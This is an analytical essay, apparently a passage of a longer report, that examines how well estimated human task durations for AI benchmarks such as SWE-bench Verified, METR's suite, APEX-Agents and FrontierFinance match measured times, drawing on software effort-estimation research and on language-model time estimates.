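Bins are quick to use and do not require more precision than annotators have. But an annotator can pick the right bin and still leave a large error. If a researcher counts every medium task in MLE-bench as 4.5 hours, the geometric mean of 2 and 10, the estimate for a 10-hour task is too low by a factor of more than two. The error can be larger in an open-ended bin, since Multi-SWE-bench labels both a 90-minute issue and a week-long one "hard". Point estimates distinguish such tasks and do not require the researcher to invent an upper limit for the longest bin, but a median of 2.34 hours looks more exact than the judgements behind it. Kwa's typical time with a range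 reduces both problems, provided that whoever uses the estimate keeps the range.

Estimating a task's duration for a second person with a different skill level shows how much the duration depends on skill. Suppose an author expects an expert to need 30 minutes and a junior two hours. A model that completes half of such tasks then has a horizon of either 30 minutes or two hours, depending on the estimate chosen. A single estimate would hide this difference. However, one author usually guesses both numbers, so an error in judging the task will probably affect both. The two estimates also don't account for context.

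A task's author knows what the task requires, including difficulties that aren't obvious from its description, and can estimate its duration at almost no cost. But the author also knows the answer, as OpenAI's annotators did, and may underestimate how long it takes to find. Authors may also have an incentive to exaggerate if a project is looking for multi-day tasks and they want theirs accepted. Independent annotators have less of a stake in the result, and using several of them can show how much people disagree, but they cost more and may lack the author's knowledge of the work.

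AISI uses both timed and estimated tasks, which allows a further check. Experts could estimate how long the timed tasks took other people before seeing the results. Their errors would indicate how far to trust their estimates for the remaining tasks, at least those of similar length.

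## How close are the guesses to measured times on benchmark tasks?

Researchers have studied for decades how well developers estimate ordinary software work, but few have checked the estimated durations of AI benchmark tasks against timed attempts. *FrontierFinance* lists six benchmarks of long tasks, including itself, and gives both an estimated and a measured duration for only two. AISI's cybersecurity suite has estimated durations for some tasks and measured durations for others. The best-known check on software tasks is METR's, which covers six issues.

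### Six issues from SWE-bench Verified

To test the time bins of SWE-bench Verified, Kwa and colleagues had baseliners resolve some of the issues. They report seven baselines on six issues but list only six durations. Four issues were a random sample from the lowest bin (less than 15 minutes) and took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. The other two came from the 1-to-4-hour bin, and each took between 2 and 3 hours.

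The table sets these results beside the durations that Kwa and colleagues assigned to the bins.

| Time bin | Issues in the benchmark | Issues timed | Assigned duration | Average measured time | Measured ÷ assigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 15 minutes | 194 | 4 | 3.9 min | 32.9 min | 8.5 |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 261 | 0 | 30 min | none | unknown |
| 1 to 4 hours | 42 | 2 | 120 min | 131.6 min | 1.1 |
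| More than 4 hours | 3 | 0 | 480 min | none | unknown |

The assigned durations are the geometric means of each bin's ends, with 1 minute and 16 hours as the outer limits.

The ratio of 8.5 overstates the annotators' error, because they said only that the work would take less than 15 minutes, not that it would take 3.9. The average measured time is 2.2 times that 15-minute limit. The remaining factor of 3.9 comes from the single number METR chose to represent the bin. If METR had set the bin's floor at five minutes instead of one, the ratio would have been 3.8, with the same annotators' answers and baseliners' times.

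The four baseline times also differ by a factor of ten, so they give only an imprecise estimate of the average. If the times for issues in this bin are log-normal, a 95 percent confidence interval for their geometric mean runs from about 6 minutes to about 3 hours. The four baselines are therefore good evidence that the typical time for METR's baseliners is not 3.9 minutes, but they don't rule out a typical time just under 15 minutes.

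The individual issues are slightly more informative. Most single baselines fall within a factor of three of a task's true duration, so the 26-minute baseline could easily be a slow attempt at a 15-minute issue. If the other two issues also take 15 minutes, their baselines of 67 and 84 minutes are 4.5 and 5.6 times too long, which is possible but unlikely for both.

In the 1-to-4-hour bin, the agreement is close, perhaps by luck. If the average of 131.6 minutes covers just the two listed attempts, neither can have taken more than about 2 hours and 25 minutes. But times of 70 minutes or 3.5 hours would also have matched the annotators' label, and two issues are too few to show much about how often such labels are right.

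METR timed nobody on issues from the other two bins, which hold 264 of the 500 issues and include the largest bin, 15 minutes to 1 hour. If the error shrinks steadily on a logarithmic scale between the two tested bins, a typical issue in this largest bin would take about 75 minutes, or 2.5 times the assigned 30 minutes. But this interpolation is based on six issues from other bins, and the labels in this bin could just as well be accurate.

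Brand and Denain think METR's results show that the annotators were too optimistic. They also warn that six issues are only about 1 percent of the benchmark, and that METR does not specify how familiar its baseliners were with the projects.

### A wrong guess or a different person?

That familiarity matters because OpenAI asked annotators to estimate the time for an engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the codebase. Kwa and colleagues say the assigned durations probably understate how long a baseliner without context needs. If their baseliners were new to the projects, the measured times include time spent learning the codebase, which OpenAI told annotators to leave out. An annotator's estimate could then be correct for the engineer described and still be far below the measured time.

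A simple calculation shows how well this could explain the pattern. Suppose every assigned duration is right for an engineer who knows the codebase, and a newcomer needs an extra 30 minutes to learn it. A 3.9-minute issue would then take the newcomer 34 minutes, almost nine times as long and close to the measured average. A two-hour issue would take 2.5 hours, only 1.25 times as long. That is within the range METR observed, though somewhat above the average.

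But misjudgement could produce much the same result, because seeing the gold patch probably led annotators to underestimate small repairs more than large ones. The six baselines fit both explanations. To tell the explanations apart, researchers would have to give engineers a few hours with each codebase before timing them. If the engineers still took well over 15 minutes, the guesses would be wrong for the person the form described.

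### What context alone can do

Another METR experiment shows that a gap this large can come from who does the work, even when nobody guesses wrong. METR took five recent issues that the maintainers of one of its own code repositories had resolved as part of their normal work, and split one into two because it contained two unrelated jobs. METR recorded how long the maintainers had taken and asked outside contractors to attempt some of the same work.

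Maintainers then scored the contractors' changes as if they were reviewing a colleague's code. A score of 1 meant they could accept the change as it was, 0.75 that it had only trivial flaws, 0.25 that it needed minor corrections first, and 0 that it was wrong and needed fundamental reworking.

| Issue | Maintainer | Contractor | Contractor ÷ maintainer | Score of the contractor's work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
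| 1 | 5 min | 81 min | 16 | 1 |
| 8 | 20 min | 113 min | 5.7 | 0.25 |
| 9, second part | 5 min | 69 min | 14 | 1 |
| 11 | 5 min | 93 min | 19 | 0.75 |

(The contractor on the second part of issue 9 worked on a slightly different version of it.)

The lowest ratio comes from the one contractor whose work the maintainers could not accept. That contractor would have needed more than the recorded 113 minutes to finish properly, so the figure is closer to a lower bound than to a measured duration. On the other issues, contractors took 14 to 19 times as long as maintainers. These ratios are rough because the maintainers' times look rounded. If a "5-minute" repair really took 8 minutes, a ratio of 16 would fall to 10.

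Issue 8 shows how contractors spend time learning things a maintainer already knows. Its description is a title and one sentence, which states that the code's bootstrapping (repeatedly resampling the data to estimate uncertainty) does not reweight runs. A contractor has to find out which weights are missing and where they belong, whereas a maintainer already knows. Some contractors, including one who asked "what is bootstrapping again?", first had to look up the tools and methods that the repository used.

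The 5-minute repairs in this table would belong in the lowest bin of SWE-bench Verified, yet each took a contractor more than an hour. METR's four baselines from that bin look unsurprising in comparison. However, the maintainers' ratio does not apply directly to OpenAI's labels, which assume an engineer who has spent a few hours in the codebase. That engineer knows more than a newcomer but much less than a maintainer, so the gap between that engineer and METR's baseliners should be smaller.

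The experiment also does not show whether context matters less on longer work. One part of issue 9 took a maintainer 235 minutes and would have been a useful test, but METR has no contractor's time to compare it with.

### Why the agents' results fitted the contractors' times

METR also ran three AI models on these issues: OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, and the newer version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Kwa and colleagues found that the maintainers' times predicted the models' results poorly, while the contractors' times were reasonably consistent with them.

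The published figures allow a rough reconstruction of this comparison. On METR's main suite, the 50% time horizon was 39 minutes for o1, 29 minutes for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 9 minutes for GPT-4o. Horizons at 80% success were about five times shorter, which gives the curve relating success to task duration a slope of about 0.86. For the four issues in the table, the curve predicts that o1 should succeed in 80% of its attempts using the maintainers' times and 33% using the contractors' times. Its actual average score was 0.43.

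The other two models point the same way. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the predictions are 76 and 28 percent, and its average score was 0.36. For GPT-4o they are 56 and 13 percent, and its average score was 0.09. (Scores are not quite success rates, because a change that the maintainers couldn't accept might still earn 0.25.)

Part of the reason is how METR calculates the horizons. It timed most of the tasks in its main suite with baseliners who lacked context, so a horizon of 39 minutes means 39 minutes of work for such a person and is not directly comparable to a maintainer's five minutes. Like the contractors, the models also had to work from the issue and the code, without the maintainers' memory of the project.

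But models and contractors struggled with different things. Contractors often didn't know the tools, while the models knew them but had trouble with the wider context of a real codebase. Issue 11 only required simple comments in ten Python files. It took a contractor 93 minutes, and the models failed in all of about 30 runs. On the second part of issue 9, which took a contractor 69 minutes, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got full marks every time. Because results varied so much between issues, the good average fit could be partly due to which four issues were chosen.

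### Time spent reading and submitting

Even someone with full context needs time to read the instructions and submit the result, which an estimate of the work itself may leave out. If this overhead takes up 25 to 75 percent of a 10-minute baseline, as it did in METR's recordings of short tasks, the work took only 2.5 to 7.5 minutes. An annotator who guessed 4 minutes for the work could be right and still appear wrong by a factor of 2.5.

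METR avoided this problem for its shortest tasks, which last only seconds, by timing them on a special web page. The clock started after the general instructions and stopped when the person answered. METR used its normal setup for longer tasks, and their durations include the overhead.

Overhead alone doesn't explain the two slowest baselines on SWE-bench Verified. On a 15-minute task, 75 percent overhead is about 11 minutes. Subtracting 11 minutes from each of the four times in the lowest bin would bring the 26-minute time down to the edge of the bin, but the two slowest attempts would still take 56 and 73 minutes. Those two baseliners must have spent most of their time on something else, such as learning the codebase or looking for the fault. The recordings also showed baseliners spending over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information, such as how to set up port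 forwarding, even though METR had designed its tasks to need little context.

### Estimates that were too long

The largest comparison comes from outside software. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark of 480 tasks written by investment bankers, management consultants and corporate lawyers for Mercor, a company that recruits such experts. The task writers estimated how long each task would take a professional in the field. Experts who had neither written nor reviewed the tasks then did 96 of them from scratch. Those 96 tasks took an average of 1.37 hours, compared with an average estimate of 1.70 hours.

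Here the guesses for the 96 timed tasks were too long by an average of 0.33 hours, or 24 percent. Vidgen and colleagues report an overestimate of 0.45 hours, or 33 percent, which is the difference between the measured average for those 96 tasks and the estimated average for all 480, 1.82 hours. The timed tasks had somewhat shorter estimates than the rest, so 24 percent is the fairer figure.

Several features of these tasks may have prevented the underestimates seen on short software issues. The task writers had produced a complete solution to each task, so they had done the work rather than only read a finished answer. They were estimating the time for a real workplace, whereas the people doing the tasks had every necessary file in one simulated environment. They were also trying to write tasks that would challenge leading models, which could have led them to overestimate the difficulty.

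The typical estimate could have been further off than the average error of 24 percent. If half the tasks took twice as long as expected and the other half took much less time than expected, the average estimated and measured times could still be similar. Judging individual estimates requires the time for each task.

### Finance tasks that took longer than a day

*FrontierFinance* reports measured times for 10 of its 25 tasks. Each task is to build a financial model, usually a large spreadsheet, from a company's public accounts. The estimates are ranges, one for each type of model, and analysts did two tasks of each type.

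| Type of financial model | Estimated hours | Measured hours |
|---|---|---|
| Merger of two companies | 12–16 | 17 and 20 |
| Three-statement (linked income statement, balance sheet and cash flow) | 13–16 | 35 and 35 |
| Leveraged buyout (a purchase financed mostly by debt) | 11–15 | 19 and 21 |
| Lender's view of a company | 10–12 | 6.5 and 7.5 |
| Discounted cash flow (a valuation from future earnings) | 8–10 | 11 and 11 |

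On average, the work took about 1.5 times as long as estimated. Eight of the ten measured times are above their estimated ranges, and the other two, for the lender models, are below theirs. The two three-statement models account for about two thirds of the total excess, so the average depends heavily on them.

The measured times are also imperfect. The analysts' work scored 77 percent on average, and the graders judged one of the ten models so flawed that an expert would do better to start over than to repair it. If only successful attempts counted, that task would have no measured duration.

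This comparison shows how much the error varies within one benchmark. With the middle of each range as the estimate, the three-statement models took 2.4 times as long as estimated and the lender models took 0.6 times as long. Even if a researcher knew that these estimates were too low by a factor of 1.5 on average, multiplying them all by 1.5 would make the estimates for the lender models worse. The correction would be even less useful for *APEX-Agents*, where it would move the estimates further from the measured times.

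All eight tasks that took more than eight hours are in finance. They are a reason to distrust narrow ranges for long tasks, but we can't tell from them whether a software engineer's 16-hour estimate is likely to be too high or too low.

### Checking durations without timing anyone

Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, tried to infer human times from the results of AI models. They first estimated the difficulty of each task from which models had solved it, using item response theory. In their formula

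p = σ(a × (θ − b))

p is the probability of success, θ is the model's ability, b is the task's difficulty, and a is how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. They then used METR's tasks to convert difficulty into time, and found that the logarithm of the human time rises roughly in a straight line with b. Each additional unit of difficulty corresponds to about 2.26 times as many hours. The line accounts for 81 percent of the variation in the logarithm of METR's durations, some of which are themselves estimates.

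Liu and colleagues tested their inferred times against recorded times on Cybench, a set of problems from cybersecurity competitions. Ninety-two percent of the inferred times were within a factor of two of the first-solve time, the time until someone in the competition solved the problem. However, they left out every problem that no model had solved, and those probably include many of the longest.

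They also gave two language models, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, the task descriptions and some example durations, and asked them to estimate how long an expert would need. The models put the problems in roughly the right order but consistently overestimated the times. This may be partly because the estimates were compared with first-solve times. Those come from the fastest competitor, so a correct estimate for an ordinary expert would also look too long.

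On SWE-bench Verified, the two language models' guesses covered too narrow a range and barely differed between the longer bins. The times that Liu and colleagues inferred from model results rose from bin to bin at about the right scale. This seems to support the annotators' estimates over the times of METR's baseliners, because if issues in the lowest bin took a contractor half an hour, models should succeed on them about as often as on METR's half-hour tasks.

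But models may instead find these issues easier because they saw them in training. The projects and their repairs are public, and Brand and Denain consider such exposure very likely. It would raise the models' success and so lower the inferred times, no matter how long a person would need to fix the issues. The agreement with the bins therefore can't replace timed attempts.

Timing 30 more attempts on the short issues would take about 23 hours of work, given that METR's four baselines in the lowest bin took an arithmetic mean of 46 minutes. That is less than 1 percent of the time spent on the baselines for METR's 2025 paper. If the times vary as widely as the first four did, 30 baselines would be enough to estimate the typical time to within a factor of about 1.5.

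## How well do developers and language models estimate software work?

Evidence on how well people estimate ordinary software work goes back to the 1980s. Most of it concerns whole projects that companies estimated before starting them. Newer studies cover single issues and estimates from language models.

### How far software projects overrun

Moløkken and Jørgensen, in *A Review of Surveys on Software Effort Estimation*, compared ten surveys published between 1984 and 2002. They concluded that 60 to 80 percent of projects cost more or finish later than planned, and that the average overrun in cost or effort is probably 30 to 40 percent. Most of the errors are underestimates. In a survey of 72 American projects, 61 percent went over budget and only 10 percent stayed under it, and the median cost overrun was 34 percent. *What We Do and Don't Know about Software Development Effort Estimation*,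 an *IEEE Software* article reprinted by InfoQ, puts the average overrun at about 30 percent and reports that this has changed little since the 1980s.

A 1994 report by the Standish Group, a consultancy, gives a much larger figure. The review reports it as an average cost overrun of 89 percent, but Jørgensen and Moløkken's *How Large Are Software Cost Overruns?* reports it as 189 percent. The two would agree if the projects had cost 189 percent of their estimates, which is an overrun of 89 percent. Both papers give reasons to doubt the figure. The Standish Group refused to explain how it chose its projects, calling this a business secret. Its questionnaire also seems to have made people record projects that finished ahead of plan as overruns of less than 20 percent.

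Even the better surveys did not use random samples. Their response rates ranged from 22.5 to 51.4 percent, and many relied on managers to report their own overruns, which the managers may have understated. Abandoned projects also have no final cost to compare with their estimates. METR's measured durations similarly leave out failed attempts.

Commercial pressure may explain part of the optimism. In two of the surveys, 8 and 16 percent of organisations said they sometimes set an estimate at the price that would win the contract, and Moløkken and Jørgensen suspect that others do so without admitting or noticing it. People who label benchmark tasks aren't bidding for contracts, so this pressure doesn't affect their estimates.

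### Bias, scatter and the use of logarithms

An average overrun of 30 percent is a poor guide to the errors on single tasks, because overestimates and underestimates partly cancel when a project adds up many tasks. Suppose a developer estimates two tasks at 4 hours each, and one takes 2 hours and the other 8. The total is 10 hours instead of the estimated 8, an overrun of 25 percent, although each estimate was wrong by a factor of two.

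The usual measure of estimation error is the ratio of actual to estimated time, which is 1.3 for a 30 percent overrun. Estimates are biased if the typical ratio differs from 1, and scattered if the ratio varies from task to task. Multiplying every estimate by the same factor can remove the bias but does not change the scatter.

In the example, the ratios are 0.5 and 2. Their ordinary average is 1.25, which looks like a bias, although one estimate was too long by the same factor as the other was too short. Logarithms treat the two errors alike:

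e = log₂(actual time / estimated time)

This gives −1 for the first task and +1 for the second, so the average error is zero. Over many tasks, the mean of e measures bias and its standard deviation measures scatter. The ordinary average is still right for a company that must pay for all ten hours. But the logarithm is better for judging single durations, because an error of one hour matters much more on a one-hour task than on a 40-hour one. METR's formula for the time horizon also uses the logarithm of the human time.

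Many studies report correlations instead. The Pearson correlation of the logarithms, r_log, measures how closely estimated and actual times follow a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Spearman's ρ compares only their order. Both are 1 for perfect agreement, and doubling every estimate changes neither.

### Two people can mean different things by an estimate

Some apparent estimation errors arise because nobody specified what the estimate meant. Jørgensen, in *Communication of software cost estimates*, describes studies of 42 software companies and 423 developers. They meant widely different things by an effort estimate and often did not say which. Grimstad, Jørgensen and Moløkken-Østvold (2005), in *Software effort estimation terminology*, argue that such vagueness makes results on estimation accuracy hard to interpret.

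An annotator's time estimate for a benchmark task can depend heavily on which statistic they report. Suppose a task has a median time of four hours and people's times scatter as METR's successful baselines do, with 80 percent within a factor of three of the median. If the times are log-normal, the most likely time is about 1.9 hours, the mean is 5.8 hours, and nine in ten people finish within 12 hours. An annotator who knew all of this could honestly answer 2, 4, 6 or 12 hours. On its form for SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI asked how long an engineer would take, which does not specify which of these numbers to give, and they fall on both sides of the form's four-hour boundary.

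### Optimism about one's own work

The planning fallacy is the tendency to expect one's own work to finish sooner than it does. In research published in 1994, Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked 37 university students when they would submit their theses. On average, the students predicted 34 days and took 56, about 1.6 times as long. Fewer than a third finished by the day they had predicted. When asked to assume that everything would go as badly as possible, the students predicted 49 days on average, which was still too short.

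These figures are in calendar days, not working hours. A student who takes a week off from the thesis misses the predicted date even if the writing takes exactly as long as expected. AI researchers don't count such weeks in a task's duration, so the factor of 1.6 doesn't apply to it.

Buehler, Griffin and Ross found that people predicting their own work mostly imagined how their plan would unfold and ignored how long similar work had taken them before. Their predictions stopped being too optimistic when they had to connect them with that past experience. People predicting how long someone else would need relied more on past experience and overestimated the time. Benchmark annotators estimate someone else's time, so the planning fallacy alone gives no reason to expect their estimates to be too short.

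### Small tasks, large tasks and stray numbers

Most of the surveys found larger or more frequent overruns on larger projects. In a Dutch survey, 28 percent of all projects overran by at least 10 percent, compared with 55 percent of those that used more than 200 person-months. In the survey of 72 American projects, however, overruns were equally likely at every size.

Laboratory work suggests that the direction of the bias can depend on how the question is asked. *Productivity forecasts depend on whether you focus on work completed* (Fradera, 2011) reports that people overestimate how long small tasks take and underestimate how long large ones take. When Torleif Halkjelsvik and colleagues instead asked how much work people would complete in a fixed period, the biases reversed, and people expected to be less productive in a long period than in a short one.

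One reading is that people adjust their estimates too little for the size of the task or the length of the period they are asked about. They name too short a time for a large task and too little work for a long period. Splitting a job into parts can also change the total estimate, because people tend to give generous times for small pieces.

If annotators behaved like the people in these experiments, they would overestimate the time needed for short software issues. METR's few timings on SWE-bench Verified suggest that annotators underestimated it, but those annotators had already seen the fixes.

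Irrelevant numbers can also pull estimates towards them, an effect psychologists call anchoring. In a classic experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median answer was 25 for people who had seen 10 and 45 for those who had seen 65. In software work, the number often comes from a customer who mentions what the job ought to cost, and Moløkken and Jørgensen think managers may not notice its influence. AcaWiki's *What we do and don't know about software development effort estimation*, which summarises the article InfoQ reprinted, lists keeping misleading and irrelevant information from estimators among the practices likely to help.

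Benchmark forms contain such numbers too. Annotators who see bins running from 15 minutes to 4 hours may assume that most tasks lie in that range, and a call for "multi-day" tasks may influence the estimates of people who then fill in a time field. Researchers could measure the effect by giving two groups of annotators the same tasks with different bins.

### What METR's developers predicted

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial of 16 developers with an average of five years' experience on their projects. The developers listed real issues they wanted to resolve and, before working on each one, forecast how long it would take with and without AI tools. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on that issue. They completed 246 issues, which took two hours on average.

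The forecasts in the table are averages from the paper. The actual times are reconstructed from two other published figures, the overall average of two hours and the 34 percent by which issues done with AI took longer before adjusting for difficulty.

| Condition | Issues | Forecast without AI | Forecast with AI | Actual time, reconstructed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI allowed | 136 | 116 min | 87 min | about 135 min |
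| AI not allowed | 110 | 106 min | 82 min | about 100 min |

For work without AI, the average forecast of 106 minutes was close to the average outcome, with no sign of the 30 percent overrun typical of projects. The developers knew their code very well, and METR had asked them to split any issue that would take more than two hours. Their forecasts may also look more accurate than they were. The developers deliberately dropped 24 issues, 11 of them because the work turned out to be too hard, and those 11 probably include some of the worst underestimates. They also reported their own times, so a forecast could have influenced the time they recorded.

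The developers' forecasts were accurate on average but not for each issue. The correlation between forecast and actual time was 0.59 without AI and 0.64 with it. Squaring these correlations shows that the forecasts accounted for about 35% and 41% of the variation in times, even though the developers were experts on the code and were predicting their own work.

The developers were much further off about the effect of AI. They expected it to shorten their work by 24 percent, but Becker and colleagues found that it lengthened the work by 19 percent, after adjusting for the difficulty of the issues. The ratio of time with AI to time without it was 1.19, nearly 1.6 times the expected 0.76. Outside experts did worse. Economists predicted a saving of 39 percent, and machine-learning researchers predicted 38 percent.

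Experience hardly corrected the error, as the developers still believed after finishing that AI had saved them 20 percent of their time. They had some sense of where AI helped, because it did not slow them down on the issues where they had forecast the largest savings. METR (2025) regarded people's poor estimates of AI speedups as a much more robust finding than the slowdown itself.

This error matters for task durations because developers now do much of their work with AI. If someone asks them afterwards how long a task would take a person without AI, they have to imagine work they did not do. The trial suggests they may overestimate that time even when their forecasts for ordinary work are sound.

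### METR's later experiment and survey

METR's second experiment began in August 2025 and included 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that AI shortened the work by 18 percent for returning developers and 4 percent for new ones, but both confidence intervals include zero. The announcement gives no new figures on the accuracy of developers' forecasts, so the 2025 results are still the ones to use for that.

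The new experiment shows why timing unaided work is becoming harder. Between 30 and 50 percent of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer avoided issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Measured durations are scarce for such long tasks. Developers who worked on something else while an agent was running also struggled to say how much time they had spent on each task.

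In a separate survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) asked how much AI had changed their speed and the value of their work. The median answers were 3 times the speed and, depending on the wording, 1.4 to 2 times the value. One question asked how many months the same work would have taken without AI. METR had intended it to be equivalent to another question about value, but the answers differed noticeably, so wording alone can shift an estimate of unaided time. METR's own employees reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew the results of the 2025 trial. Nobody timed these respondents working without AI, so the survey cannot show whose answers were most accurate.

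### Claude's estimates against tracked tickets

Language models can estimate how long thousands of tasks take at almost no cost. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) used the company's language model, Claude, to estimate how long a competent professional would need to do the work in each of 100,000 conversations between users and Claude without AI. The estimates averaged about 90 minutes.

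Anthropic tested how well Claude Sonnet 4.5 could estimate the time needed for 1,000 tickets from open-source software projects, and compared its estimates with the developers' own. The tickets came from JIRA, a program in which teams describe pieces of work and can record the hours they expect and the hours they spend. The model saw only the title and description of each ticket and, in one version of the test, ten other tickets with their actual times.

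| Estimator | What the estimator knew | Rank correlation with tracked time (ρ) | Correlation of logarithms (r_log) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | the codebase, the background and past tickets | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | title and description | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with ten examples | title, description and ten timed tickets | 0.39 | 0.48 |

Anthropic's description of Claude's estimates as only slightly worse than the developers' fits how well they ranked the tickets by duration, but it understates the gap in predicting hours. On a log scale, the squared correlation between estimated and actual times was 0.45 for the developers and 0.21 for Claude, so Claude's estimates accounted for less than half as much of the variation in actual times.

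If the tickets' times are log-normal and about two thirds of them lie within a factor of four of the typical time, then after correcting for any bias, about two thirds of the actual times would lie within a factor of 2.8 of a developer's estimate and 3.4 of Claude's. Always guessing the typical time, with no knowledge of the ticket, would be only a little worse than Claude, with a factor of four. The real spread of times may differ from the one assumed here.

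The comparison may also overstate the accuracy of both developers and Claude, because developers may record hours that match their estimates and Claude may have seen some of these public tickets in training. Anthropic needed estimates for conversations, which was a different task. Claude had to give a number for each ticket without explanation, whereas for the conversations it could reason for a few sentences and saw the finished work as well as the request. Accuracy on the tickets is therefore only weak evidence of accuracy on the 100,000 conversations.

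Anthropic also asked Claude for the same estimates with different wordings, such as "employee with appropriate skills" and "skilled professional". Over 1,800 conversations, the log correlations between the versions were 0.89 to 0.93, which shows that the wording makes little difference to how Claude ranks the tasks. These correlations don't measure accuracy, because a model that made the same mistake every time could produce equally high ones.

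### Why the estimates cover too narrow a range

Claude overestimated the short tickets and underestimated the long ones, so its estimates covered a narrower range than the actual times. Anthropic therefore warns that the real differences in length between tasks may be larger than it reports. It adds that Claude tended to overestimate overall.

Some compression is unavoidable when an estimator has little information. If a ticket's description does not reveal whether the work will take an hour or a week, the sensible answer is somewhere in between. The size of the effect follows from the correlation. Assume log-normal times and an estimator who is well calibrated, meaning that tasks with the same estimate really do take that long on average (in logarithms). For a task that takes k times the typical time, the average estimate is then

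k^(r²) times the typical time,

where r is the log correlation. With Claude's r of 0.46, a task that takes ten times as long as usual would get an estimate of only about 1.6 times the usual length. With the developers' 0.67, it would be 2.8 times. Claude is not necessarily calibrated in this way, but the calculation shows that even an ideal estimator with so little information would rate most very long tasks far too short.

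For the same reason, the bias that researchers find depends on how they sort tasks. If they sort by actual time, a calibrated estimator appears to underestimate long tasks and overestimate short ones. This apparent bias disappears if they sort by estimated time. So a finding that "long tasks take longer than people think" can be true of tasks that turned out long but not of tasks that people labelled as long. AI benchmarks select and group tasks by their labels, so sorting by estimated time is the relevant comparison for them.

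### Tests with newer models

METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5 to estimate how long an experienced engineer with full context would need for work that METR staff had done with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The data were 5,305 transcripts from seven people. GPT-5 had to count only successful work and leave out time spent setting up agents.

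METR checked the judge against 34 human estimates. Staff estimated their own sessions for 26 transcripts, and one person estimated the other 8 using only the resulting code changes and issues. The judge was typically within a factor of two to three of the human figure, and r_log was 0.83. METR sets this beside the 0.67 and 0.46 to 0.48 from Anthropic's test, but Anthropic compared estimates with tracked time, while METR compared a model's estimates with human estimates. If GPT-5 and the staff shared a mistake, such as overestimating the work behind a large code change, METR's correlation would rise.

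In most of the 34 cases, GPT-5 gave a longer time than the human did. METR offers several explanations. Staff specialise, so they would finish their usual work faster than the generic engineer in the prompt. The judge also tended to count a session as successful unless the user had objected, and it could not detect when a later session undid the work of an earlier one. In a separate check, several staff members estimated how much time the agent had saved them over a few days, and all their figures were lower than the judge-based ones.

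The two language models that Liu and colleagues tested for *BRIDGE* also overestimated the times for cybersecurity problems, though partly because the comparison times came from the fastest competitors. The models in all three studies thus tended to overestimate, whereas software projects usually take longer than people plan. Replacing human guesses with a model's may therefore change the direction of the error as well as its size.

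### What carries over to benchmark annotators

The typical project overrun of about 30 percent is a poor correction for benchmark durations. It comes from organisations that estimated their own future work, sometimes with a contract at stake, whereas benchmark annotators estimate how long a stranger would need for work that somebody has usually finished. Judging a stranger's work seems to push estimates up, and seeing the solution probably pushes them down, but nobody has measured the combined effect. Comparisons on other benchmarks do not establish its direction either, since the estimates were mostly too short for *FrontierFinance* and too long on average for *APEX-Agents*.

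The scatter is more likely to carry over to annotators' estimates. Even when developers knew the code, the person doing the work and the history of similar work, their estimates left more than half of the variation in times unexplained, both in METR's trial and on the JIRA tickets. An annotator who has had a few hours with a codebase lacks most of that knowledge, and the gold patch makes up for only some of it. Averaging several annotators' estimates would reduce the scatter due to individual judgement, but not the scatter due to information they all lacked.

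Tasks of one to five days also fall between the lengths that these studies mostly cover. METR's trial covers issues of about two hours, and the project surveys mostly cover work of many months. One practice that AcaWiki lists is using the errors of past estimates to set a minimum and a maximum for new ones. Doing this for a 16-hour benchmark task would require people's prior estimates and measured completion times for similar tasks.

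## How many tasks of a day or longer have been timed?

There are very few measured times for tasks of a day or longer. METR's suite is the best-documented collection of long software tasks, but most of its tasks rated at eight hours or more have no successful baseline, and the share without one has grown.

### The counts in METR's suite

All 21 tasks with estimated durations in the 2025 analysis by Kwa and colleagues were in HCAST. METR published separate counts for long tasks in January 2026, when it released the larger Time Horizon 1.1 suite.

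| | 2025 suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks rated at 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Of these, timed | 6 | 5 |
| Of these, estimated | 8 (57%) | 26 (84%) |

The new suite has 17 more long tasks than the old one but one fewer timed long task. A much larger share of the shorter tasks have been timed. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29 percent of the 228 tasks lack a usable measurement, which would mean that about 66 have estimated durations. Of those, 26 are long tasks, so the durations of about 40 of the 197 shorter tasks, or one in five, would be estimates.

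METR puts none of the long tasks above 30 hours, which is less than four working days. METR also warns on its results page that time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

METR also revised the human times of 26 tasks for Time Horizon 1.1, about one in six of those it kept from the old suite. (These are not the 26 untimed long tasks, though the two groups may overlap.) METR had changed 13 of the tasks themselves, so new times are expected for those. The other 13 kept their definitions, so METR either got a new measurement or revised its judgment of how long the same work takes. The announcement does not give the size of the changes.

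METR published a further update in November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks "estimated to take humans far longer" than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. That wording suggests that researchers also estimated many of the new durations rather than measuring them, but a news summary is weak evidence for this. The counts in the table predate the update.

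### The timed long tasks are probably all from RE-Bench

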